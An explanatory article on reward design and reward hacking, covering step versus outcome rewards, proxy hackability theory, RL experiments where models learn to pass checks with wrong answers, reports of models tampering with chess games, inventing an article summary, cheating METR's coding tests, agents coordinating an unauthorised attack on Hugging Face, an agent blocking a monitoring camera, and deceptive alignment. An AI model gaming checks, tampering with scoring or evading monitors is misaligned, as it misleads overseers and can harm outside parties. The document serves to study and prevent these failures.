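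If the reward is the minimum step score, a model can still score well by avoiding difficult steps. A solution that restates the question accurately and then stops might have no step below 0.95, while a real attempt at a hard problem includes a few steps that the reward model scores lower. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, has the same weakness. To prevent this, the developer also has to check that the model reached an answer, preferably the right one.

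### Paying for progress

Another way to stop padding is to reward a step only for how much it improves the chance of a right answer. If $V(x_{1:t})$ is the probability that the model will end up with the right answer after writing the first $t$ steps, the reward for step $t$ is

$$r_t = V(x_{1:t}) - V(x_{1:t-1})$$

Suppose the chance is 0.4 at the start:

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Reward |
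|---|---|---|
| Sets up the right equation | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Restates the question | 0.6 | 0 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Corrects the slip | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Gives the right answer | 1 | 0.4 |

The rewards add up to 0.6, which is the final 1 minus the initial 0.4. Restating the question earns nothing, and the model can't gain by making mistakes and then correcting them. This is potential-based shaping without discounting, with the chance of success as the potential, so the best policies are the same as under the outcome reward. The last line also fits this form, since the model earns 1 for the right answer and loses the 0.6 it had built up.

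The chance of reaching a right answer from each point in a solution is hard to estimate. A developer can have the model finish the solution many times from each point and count the right answers. With 16 attempts and a true chance of 0.5, the estimate is typically off by about 0.125, which is enough to hide the effect of a step that raises the chance by 0.05. A solution with ten steps also takes 160 extra attempts. If she instead trains a reward model to predict the chances, it will make mistakes, but they cancel over a whole solution as long as she scores the end by the real outcome and doesn't change the predictor partway through.

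Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, developed a related reward for robots. It compares how often an action in a given situation occurred in past successes, $w^+$, with how often it occurred in past failures, $w^-$:

$$r(s,a) = r_{\text{outcome}}(s) + \lambda\,\text{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{w^+(s,a)}{w^-(s,a)}\right)$$

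An action that occurred in 30% of successes and 10% of failures gets a bonus of $\lambda \log 3$, or about $1.1\lambda$. The clip keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. Tsao and colleagues prove that if nothing after the starting state is random, any policy that is best under this reward is also best under the outcome reward. They report that this reward made one robot model train about twice as fast. Text generation meets the condition about randomness, but the proof relies on counts of exact repeats of a situation, and a language model rarely writes the same long text twice. A developer would have to replace the counts with a trained classifier, as Tsao and colleagues do for robots, and the proof doesn't cover the classifier's errors.

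None of this solves the problem with 16/64. Crossing out the 6s leads directly to the right answer, so a progress reward gives that step a high score. Rewarding progress assigns credit for right answers more precisely, but it doesn't check that the reasoning is sound.

### When the steps are the answer

A mathematical proof with unsound reasoning fails even if its conclusion is true. A proof question usually states the conclusion, so there is no final answer to check against an answer key. DeepSeek itself made this argument in November 2025 when it published DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for writing proofs. The company pointed out that a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, and that many mathematical tasks require a rigorous derivation.

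DeepSeek therefore went back to a learned reward. It trained one model to grade proofs, with 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a serious flaw, and used the grades to train another model to write proofs. The grader had the same problem as in the 16/64 example. If DeepSeek rewarded it only for matching a human expert's grade, it could reach the right grade by inventing a flaw. So DeepSeek added a check on whether the flaws it listed were real.

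A grading scheme like this is a simple rubric. Developers use longer rubrics for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer but an expert can list what a good one contains. Another model usually decides which items the response satisfies, and the reward is the weighted share:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 if not. Suppose somebody describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 4 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 2 for explaining possible causes, 2 for plain language and 1 for asking about other symptoms. A response that does everything except recommend an ambulance still earns 5/9, or about 0.56. If the ambulance is essential, the developer should make it a condition for earning any reward, for the same reason that the owner of the robot arm might set a limit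 on jerk instead of a penalty.

A rubric can also contain the designer's guesses about method. The criterion "explains possible causes" may describe something patients want, or something the expert merely expects to go along with good advice. In the second case, the reward encourages the model to list causes whether or not they help.

### Steps as a fallback

Even with an answer key, a model learns little from the hardest problems if only its answers are rewarded. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, all the attempts in a group of 16 will fail about 85% of the time. They then all get the same reward, so comparing them teaches the model nothing. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that after one pass through the training data, a small model still failed every attempt on 39.9% of MATH problems and 78.2% of problems in a harder set.

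VeriGate uses step scores only on problems where every attempt is wrong. If some attempts are right and others wrong, the model learns from the answers alone. The step scores come from a process reward model. Each step is credited with the sum of its own score and all later ones, and VeriGate compares these sums across all the attempts at the problem.

These are the average scores on six mathematics tests for a model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, worked out from the results that Agrawal and colleagues list for each test:

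| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 24.8% |
| Answers only, with an improved training method (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, ignoring answers | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when every attempt fails | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step scores, ignoring answers | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Training on the product of the step scores cut accuracy by more than half, even though Lightman and colleagues had successfully used the same product to choose among finished solutions. When Agrawal and colleagues based the reward on the answers wherever possible, they recovered most of the lost accuracy.

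A second process reward model also scored the solutions. The model trained on the product averaged 0.51 from the reward model used in its training and 0.03 from the second one, so it had mostly learned to write solutions that the first one scores highly. VeriGate's averages were 0.20 and 0.14.

The advantage over rewarding answers is less impressive. Agrawal and colleagues report an average relative gain of about 20%, but accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points, and about two-thirds of that came from a single test. For a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 1.6 points. On the hard problems they used to study reward hacking, hardly any answers became correct under either method.

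Agrawal and colleagues prove that a model can't gain by shifting or scaling all the sums for a problem in the same way, because the comparison cancels the change. The comparison doesn't cancel padding, though. If every step in two failed attempts scores 0.5, the first step of an eight-step attempt gets 4 and the first step of a four-step attempt gets 2, so the longer attempt looks better. The gate limits this by switching off the step scores once any attempt succeeds.

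*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes to avoid learned step scores. It breaks a task into operations with declared input and output types, and a program checks each step against its declaration. Persuasive wording can't help a step pass such a check, but the check may test very little. Crossing out the 6s turns one fraction into another, so a check on types alone would accept it.

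A third approach tries to teach step checking from answers alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to read solutions, think about them and predict whether the answer is right. The model is rewarded only for correct predictions, but it also gets better at spotting bad steps, much as the outcome reward model did in 2022. This should work where a right answer depends on sound steps, so it suits long calculations better than questions that a lucky guess can answer.

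### Which tasks suit which reward

Uesato and colleagues suggest rewarding outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of them is available, and steps otherwise. The later results mostly fit. For competition mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, answers have proved a better basis for long training than learned step scores, which are more useful for choosing among finished solutions or for problems that the model never solves. (Whether the program's check is as reliable as it looks is a separate problem.)

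Outcome rewards also suit the design of computer chip layouts. An engineer can measure a layout's area and power consumption without knowing how to design a better one. Scoring the steps would take detailed expertise and could steer the search away from layouts that no expert would have tried.

A tutor's student needs the explanation as well as the answer, so a right answer with a muddled derivation is a poor result. The same is true for an assistant that answers factual questions, if its users can't trust an answer without seeing where it came from. In these cases, scoring the steps is consistent with Sutton and Barto's advice, because sound steps are part of what the designer wants.

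The hardest cases are those where the outcome is measurable but the model can influence the measurement in ways nobody wants. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction over time, which could raise that total by nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each response on its own merits, and later ratings don't count towards that response's reward, the assistant earns nothing extra for changing what they will want next month. Uesato and colleagues didn't test this, since school mathematics gives a model no opportunity to change people's preferences. The approach also requires raters who can tell a good response from a manipulative one without waiting to see its effects.

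Lightman and colleagues consider step rewards inherently safer because they directly reward reasoning that people endorse. But a person or a reward model can score only the reasoning that the language model writes down. Uesato and colleagues warn that this written reasoning need not match the computation that produces the answer, so a model could learn to write steps that people approve of while reaching its answers in some other way.

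## What happens when the check on the result can be satisfied without the result?

A developer who wants working code can't reward a language model for exactly that, because nobody can run a program on every possible input. Instead, she tests the program on a few inputs and rewards the model if the outputs are right. Passing the tests stands in for working code, as the game's score stood in for finishing the race in CoastRunners.

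Suppose the task is to write a function that says whether a number is prime, and the tests try 2, 9 and 17. A model can write a real check for primes, or it can write a function that answers "prime" for 2 and 17 and "not prime" for everything else, which passes all three tests but is wrong about 3. Both functions earn a reward of 1. Sutton and Barto advise the designer to leave the method open, and that includes memorising the tests. If attempts at a real check pass 60% of the time and memorised answers always pass, training will favour memorising.

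Language models learn such shortcuts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes a result by Helff and colleagues on puzzles that require a model to infer a general rule from labelled examples. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check issues the reward, as in DeepSeek's training.) The trained models often listed each example's label instead of inferring the rule. The checking program accepted the lists because it tested only whether the labels were right.

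### When is a proxy safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can be sure that raising a proxy will never lower what she really wants. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

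where $J$ is the expected return. An agent that moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ scores higher and serves its designer worse.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If she rewards only the attic, the robot earns 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although she would prefer the other two. If she rewards the attic and the bedroom, the reward still leaves out the kitchen, but no set of rooms earns more than another while being worth less to her.

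The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the kitchen, while another cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing. Cleaning the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner but earns a proxy reward of 0. Cleaning the attic half the time is worth 0.5 and earns 0.5, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping meets this condition because it lowers every policy's return by the same amount, but a set of tests that accepts some broken programs does not.

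A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. Unless the rewards used as the check and the rewards for the intended result rank policies the same way, some change in those frequencies raises the return under the first and lowers it under the second. An agent that can choose any policy can make that change.

The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It applies to any set of policies with some room to vary in every direction, so the result still holds if the designer considers only policies that are close to the best under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness.

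That result no longer holds if the agent must choose from a finite list, as the robot did when it simply picked its rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward then has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies somewhat differently and doesn't treat them all as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small error in this theorem. If the list contains only two policies, another reward can only rank them the same way, reverse them or treat them as equal, so a safe proxy that differs from the original reward must treat them as equal, which makes it useless. The corrected theorem requires that the policies' action frequencies don't all lie on a single line. Even then, it guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and the designer still has to find it.

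A hackable reward need not lead to hacking. A reward is hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny or no training run would ever encounter the pair. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so. The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking for nearly every imperfect proxy, but how often training leads to hacking, and how much damage follows, must be determined by experiment.

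Two experiments from 2026 measured this with tasks where the researchers could compute the true score. Both are preprints that have not completed peer review.

### Two digits out of twelve

Moya and colleagues built a task in which they knew exactly what the check missed. Each question gives a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, followed by six digits to replace. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 121221 becomes 12 21 12 21 21 12. An answer is correct only if all twelve digits are right, but the reward check covers only the last two.

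Every question also included a hint in which the last two digits were right and the first ten were not. A model that copied the hint would pass the check with a wrong answer.

The model was a small one, with half a billion parameters. Moya and colleagues first trained it on examples, and in the last stage of this preparation 30% of the examples were correct solutions, 30% were copied hints and 40% had a wrong final digit. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, comparing the responses to each question with one another as DeepSeek had done. These are the averages over five runs on new questions:

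| Responses | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the check | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Are correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Pass the check but are wrong | 39.1% | 97.2% |

All five runs had the same result. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought the model was nearly perfect, while it was losing almost all of its ability to do the task.

If $p$ is the share of responses that pass and $q$ is the share of those that are wrong, the share of correct responses is

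$$p_{\text{correct}} = p\,(1-q)$$

Training raises $p$ but doesn't directly constrain $q$, because a correct answer and a copied hint earn the same reward. Here $p$ rose from 0.695 to 0.994, but $q$ also rose, from 0.562 to 0.978, which more than cancelled the gain from the higher $p$.

Moya and colleagues trace the growth of $q$ to two effects. First, responses influence training in proportion to how often the model produces them, so a cheat that is already common is reinforced more. Second, reinforcing correct answers can also reinforce the cheat, if correct answers share some feature that rejected answers lack and cheating answers have even more of it. This second effect can also hold the cheat back.

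Whether correctness improves therefore depends partly on how many of the passing responses are wrong at the start. In a simpler simulation where two-thirds of responses initially passed, correctness improved throughout when 10% of those passing responses were wrong. When 30% were wrong, it rose for a while and then fell. When 50% were wrong, it fell from the beginning.

In the language-model experiment, Moya and colleagues taught the model to copy hints and put a hint in every question. The experiment therefore shows what a faulty reward can do to a model that already cheats about as often as it solves the problem, but not that a model would discover the cheat by itself. The effect on a model that already cheats is still a realistic worry, because a model trained on a great deal of human text and code has seen plenty of shortcuts.

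Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer can't detect the cheating from the questions, the responses and the check's verdicts alone. A second developer who cared only about the last two digits would have exactly the same records, even though her model had improved. Any test of those records that flagged the first model would therefore also flag hers. The proof deliberately excludes outside knowledge of the task. Someone who worked through a few of the answers by hand would quickly notice the problem.

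### Citing everything

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied models that had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a software agent's request. Each policy is a list of rules about ten features of the request, such as the agent's role and the tool it wants to use. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features determined any decision.

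The true score combines precision, the share of the cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the explanation includes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

(The full score also deducts points for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.)

One of the proxies instead tested whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision. Citing extra features can't make an explanation insufficient, so this proxy doesn't penalize them. Suppose three features settle a decision, and the model cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. The explanation gets full marks from the proxy, but its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its true score is about 0.55.

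Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on this proxy. At the end it scored 0.940 on the proxy when tested on security policies it hadn't seen in training, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. It had learned to pad its explanations, and the average number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5, and from 5.1 to 8.6 in a second run.

They also trained copies of the same model on other rewards. All of them started from a true score of 0.731:

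| What the reward measured | True score after training |
|---|---|
| The true score itself | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall without precision | 0.692 |
| Only whether the stated decision is right | 0.714 |
| The true score, with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| The true score, with a language model reading the citations | 0.865 |

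Random misreading did about as much damage as the proxy that encouraged padding. With random misreading, though, the developer would have noticed that something was wrong, because the noisy rewards averaged only 0.515 and 0.346 at the end of training. She would have had no such warning from the proxy for sufficiency, which was close to its maximum.

The padded explanations came from a proxy that scored the model's reasons, so they are not evidence against rewarding outcomes. The closest thing to an outcome reward was the check on the decision alone. It failed because nearly every response already stated the right decision, so the reward reached its maximum almost at once and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The check also did not measure the explanation, which is the result that matters in this task.

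Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software, another model and different settings. In all ten repeat runs, models trained on the sufficiency proxy ended with lower true scores than models trained on the exact score, and in seven the gap exceeded two standard errors. But the gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218. They tested several explanations for this difference, and none accounted for it. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

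### Winning at chess by changing the game

Even a win at chess, Sutton and Barto's example, can be faked, because a computer that rewards a win has to read the result from somewhere, such as a file that stores the position. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at the research group Palisade Research reported an experiment in which they told language models to win against a strong chess program and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay their opponent. Older kinds of language model generally did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

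The researchers prompted these models but did not train them, so the models did not learn to tamper from a reward for winning at chess. The study therefore doesn't show that Sutton and Barto's chess agent would learn to do it. An agent that can only make legal moves can't tamper. The study does show that there are more ways to satisfy an instruction to win when the player can also change how the result is recorded.

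Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for the same tendency in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, a model had to complete a set of written tasks, but the file for one task was empty. The automatic check looked only for an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program, saw this, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. In another setting, models that had missed a sales quota could reach it by recording sales that didn't count.

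Every leading model tested exploited the check at least sometimes in most of the settings. Four pairs of models were compared to find out whether training contributes to this. In each pair, one model had received reinforcement learning for reasoning and the other was an earlier version. The trained model cheated more in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. Averaged over the pairs, the increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

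Part of that increase may come from greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models had more trouble with the complicated tasks, and a model has to get far enough to submit an answer before it can submit a fake one. The researchers also designed some of the settings to make cheating easy, so the rates don't measure how often a model would cheat in ordinary use.

### One model, three measurements

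METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran into the same problem when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

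METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended on what to do with those attempts, as R&D World reports:

| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

METR normally counts a cheat as a failure. A tester who looked only at whether the final check passed would have counted it as a success and reported a time horizon at least 24 times as long. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed most of the evidence from some of the longest tasks, and the resulting estimate had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

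METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.) The tests measured a finished model, but a developer who used the same checks as a training reward would also have to decide whether to take the model's method into account. If she ignored it, every successful cheat would earn full reward.

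Cheating on a test can also harm people who have nothing to do with it, and a score that records only whether an agent passed does not count that harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they organised it on an unauthorised shared message board. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents took part in the wider activity and that much of their effort went into getting the scorer to accept cheats. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, so their account is early.

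### Better checks

The most direct fix is to improve the check. A developer can add tests, hide them from the model, or generate new ones for every attempt. In the primes example, testing a few hundred random numbers would expose the memorised answers. There is plenty of room for improvement. A 2026 study by Rajan, cited by Arunkumar and colleagues, found that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, accept an incorrect solution.

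Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing the check before training anything on it. They wrote explanations of known quality and counted how often each proxy preferred the worse of two. The check on the decision alone did so 50.4% of the time, about the same as chance, and the proxy for sufficiency did so 20.8% of the time. A language model judge got 9% of comparisons wrong on the training policies, and the model trained with it did about as well as those trained on the true score. That was a single run, so it is weak support for judges in general.

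They also advise developers to make a check too strict rather than too lenient if they can't make it accurate. In the original experiment, proxies that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them, for the same amount of misranking that reached the model in training. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 1.7 to 7.3. A lenient check rewards bad attempts, which the model can learn to make more often, whereas a strict one mostly leaves good attempts unrewarded.

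A developer can also audit responses during training. Moya and colleagues audited a random selection of the responses that had passed the check, comparing all twelve digits, and adjusted the training to make the wrong ones less likely. The final model was correct 2.2% of the time without audits, 95.2% with one in four passing responses audited (about 72 audits per run), and 97.2% with all of them audited.

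These audits took little effort and were never wrong, because a program could compute the full answer. In that situation, the developer could use the full check as the reward. Audits are most useful when a thorough check exists but takes too much effort to run every time, such as when an experienced programmer has to read the code. The auditor then makes mistakes too, and a model can learn to produce errors that she overlooks.

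Skalse and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion from their theorem. They recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy separately before anyone uses it. The reward can still be hacked, but a high score alone is never the reason for trusting the policy.

### Limits on the method

Developers can also forbid particular methods. They can tell a coding model not to edit the tests, and they can store the tests where the model has no permission to change them. Such permissions enforce the textbook's assumption that an agent can't alter its own reward.

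Such a rule doesn't conflict with the advice to leave the method open. Telling a chess agent not to alter the stored position, for example, only spells out what winning means, because nobody who alters the position has won a game of chess. An instruction to control the centre would instead give the agent a belief about how to win, which may be wrong.

Instructions alone are not reliable. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicitly telling a model not to exploit a weakness substantially reduced cheating but didn't end it. Giving the model a way to report that it couldn't do the task had a similar effect.

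When a developer enforces a rule through the reward, how well it works depends on how often she catches violations. Suppose passing the check earns a reward of 1, honest attempts at a hard task pass 30% of the time, and cheating always passes but earns nothing if she detects it. If she detects half of the cheats, cheating earns 0.5 on average, while honest work earns 0.3. She has to catch more than 70% of cheats before honest work earns more. Penalising the visible signs of a bad method can also teach a model to hide the method instead of giving it up.

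The list of forbidden methods is also never complete. A developer who forbids editing the tests may not think to forbid a program that recognises when somebody is testing it. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward could in principle rule out all tampering if the state recorded the tampering's effects, but the designer would have to know which effects to record.

### Approval before the outcome

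Some cheats take several steps to set up. Suppose a model first writes the tests for a program and then writes the program. Its program passes 60% of the time if the tests are thorough, and always passes if they are trivial. When the reward for passing also reinforces how the model wrote the tests, it learns to write trivial ones.

In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a training method that breaks this link, called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns each step only from the reward for that step, as it would with a discount factor of 0. An overseer supplies the foresight by judging how useful each step is likely to be before the outcome is known. If she gives thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.2, the agent learns to write thorough tests, even though trivial ones would have helped it later.

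The researchers tried this on a similar coding task. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were too easy, and with MONA it didn't. They also simulated an agent that pushes boxes into a hole, monitored by a camera that is supposed to stop it after the first box. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera so it could push in more boxes, while the MONA agent did the job as intended. These were small, purpose-built tests, and the researchers knew in advance which cheat to look for.

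MONA resembles the proposal by Uesato and colleagues to have people rate each response on its own merits. It differs from the step scores used in mathematics because the overseer judges both whether a step is correct and whether it is a good thing to do next.

The drawback is that the agent can learn a long-term plan only if the overseer can see the point of each step. Suppose a chess agent could win by giving up its queen for an advantage that appears fifteen moves later. A reward for winning can eventually teach it the sacrifice, but an overseer who doesn't foresee the advantage will disapprove, and the agent will keep its queen. The agent may still play better than the overseer, since recognising a good move is often easier than finding one, but it is much less likely to discover moves that nobody had thought of.

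MONA also doesn't prevent a cheat that fits into a single step. If a model hard-codes the answers to 2, 9 and 17 into its function and the overseer doesn't notice, the function earns full reward immediately.

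## Does rewarding the right result give a system the right goal?

Suppose the developer in the primes example replaces her three tests with perfect ones, so that only working code earns a reward. The model can still learn the wrong goal if something else always accompanied working code during training, because the reward then fits both goals equally well.

In *goal misgeneralisation*, a trained system in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its designer rewarded. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish this from reward hacking because the feedback was correct but consistent with several goals, whereas in reward hacking it was incorrect.

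The two failures also differ in how well the agent scores on the reward it was trained with. The boat in CoastRunners scored higher than human players on that measure. An agent that has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward scores poorly on that reward once its surroundings change.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only collecting the coin earns reward, so the reward specifies the result but not how to achieve it.

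In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay against the wall at the right-hand end. A program generated the levels, so the obstacles varied, and the agents became good at getting past them. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran straight past it to the end of the level.

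During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward, and any number of additional levels of the same kind would still have rewarded both equally.

An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it quite often, which makes the failure easy to miss. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected 59.13% of the moved coins, while a baseline agent collected 55.50%. The small difference could be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It didn't seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

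Langosco and colleagues found that the agents learned to pursue the coin much better when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Those levels added surprisingly little incentive to seek the coin. Suppose a coin-seeking agent always earns the full reward of 10, and one that runs right hits a moved coin by luck 55% of the time. The second agent averages 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.5 = 9.91, less than 1% below the first, a difference that a designer looking at average reward would hardly notice.

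Variety helps only if it separates the right goal from the wrong one, and sometimes the designer hasn't decided which is right. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in the reward had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

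### Following a bad guide

Shah and colleagues describe a case that arose in an agent built for another purpose. The agent moves through a simulated landscape and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for a wrong one. During training, a second character sometimes walked the correct route, and the agent learned to follow that character and remember the order.

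The researchers then replaced this guide with one that always took a wrong route. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to notice the mistake and start exploring. But the guide had never been wrong in training, so the agent had never needed to use the information that way.

A less competent agent would have lost less reward. When the researchers turned the agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that does nothing usually ends up with a reward of about 0 or 1, while the agent that skilfully followed the bad guide kept losing reward.

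Researchers deliberately produced many of the known examples, so these examples don't show how often the problem occurs in practice, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

### An objective inside the agent

An agent that runs to the right may have learned only a set of reflexes, such as jumping when there is a gap ahead. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues consider a more worrying possibility. Training searches through possible settings of a neural network for one that earns a high reward. The network it finds might itself search through possible plans and pick those that score well on an objective of its own.

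Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its internal objective the *mesa-objective*. The designer writes only the reward, and training keeps whichever mesa-objective produces good results in the training environment. She therefore has to solve both *outer alignment*, which means making the reward match what she wants, and *inner alignment*, which means making the mesa-objective match the reward. Sutton and Barto's advice concerns only outer alignment.

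In their example, an agent earns 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. Suppose it then enters a maze with a blue door, a red object that isn't a door, and, to extend the example, a keyboard on which it can type in its own reward:

| What the agent learned to pursue | Reward in training | Where it goes in the new maze |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | 1 | The blue door |
| Red things | 1 | The red object |
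| Reward itself | 1 | The keyboard |

The designer can't tell from the training rewards which of these agents she has. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a harder case, *deceptive alignment*. An agent with the wrong objective might understand enough about its training to behave well there to protect its chance of pursuing that objective later. It would earn the same reward as an agent with the right objective, so scoring its results more accurately wouldn't help.

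This account describes a possibility. Hubinger and colleagues write that the conditions under which training produces a mesa-optimiser are very poorly understood, and many trained systems may not contain one. A network can achieve a result without representing it as an objective, just as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

### Reward as reinforcement

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against assuming that a trained agent will pursue reward itself. His argument concerns methods that adjust the policy directly. A basic version is the COACH update with the return $G_t$ in place of a person's feedback:

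$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ is another way to write the fraction in COACH's formula. The return only determines how strongly training reinforces the action. The network doesn't have to represent the return, let alone pursue it.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The computations that led to the reward are probably about recognising and moving rubbish, so the button press strengthens them. If the robot later works out how the button functions, it still has no particular reason to seize the button. Pressing it could even change the robot so that it stopped tidying, and a robot that pursues tidiness would avoid that.

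Turner considers the objection that training selects agents for high reward, and so should produce agents that pursue reward. He replies that it selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that pursues red objects does as well as one that pursues reward. He also points out that theorems guaranteeing the best policy usually require the agent to try everything, which no real agent does. For example, if an agent never presses a button that gives reward, training can't reinforce pressing it.

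On this view, a designer should choose rewards based on the habits and goals they will produce in the agent, even if those rewards don't rank results in the order she would. Turner notes that shaping rewards already don't fit the idea that a reward expresses what the designer ultimately prefers. This removes part of the reason for Sutton and Barto's advice. Turner's argument would give the designer no reason to avoid rewarding an intermediate step if doing so reliably produced an agent with the right goal.

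*Two notions of a goal* separates two meanings of "goal" that the dispute tends to confuse. A goal can be the measure of success that guides learning, or a state that the agent tries to bring about. After training ends, the agent keeps choosing actions, but the reward no longer changes the agent. In CoinRun, reward was certainly the goal in the first sense, but the agents' behaviour suggests that it wasn't in the second.

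### What the game experiments can settle

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) and Turner both allow for an agent that pursues red things instead of doors. They differ more clearly on the keyboard example. Hubinger and colleagues don't rule out an agent that pursues reward itself, while Turner expects such an agent only if thoughts about reward were already guiding its actions when training reinforced them.

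The game experiments fit Turner's expectation. The CoinRun agents pursued something that had accompanied reward, and the agent with the bad guide ignored the rewards it could see.

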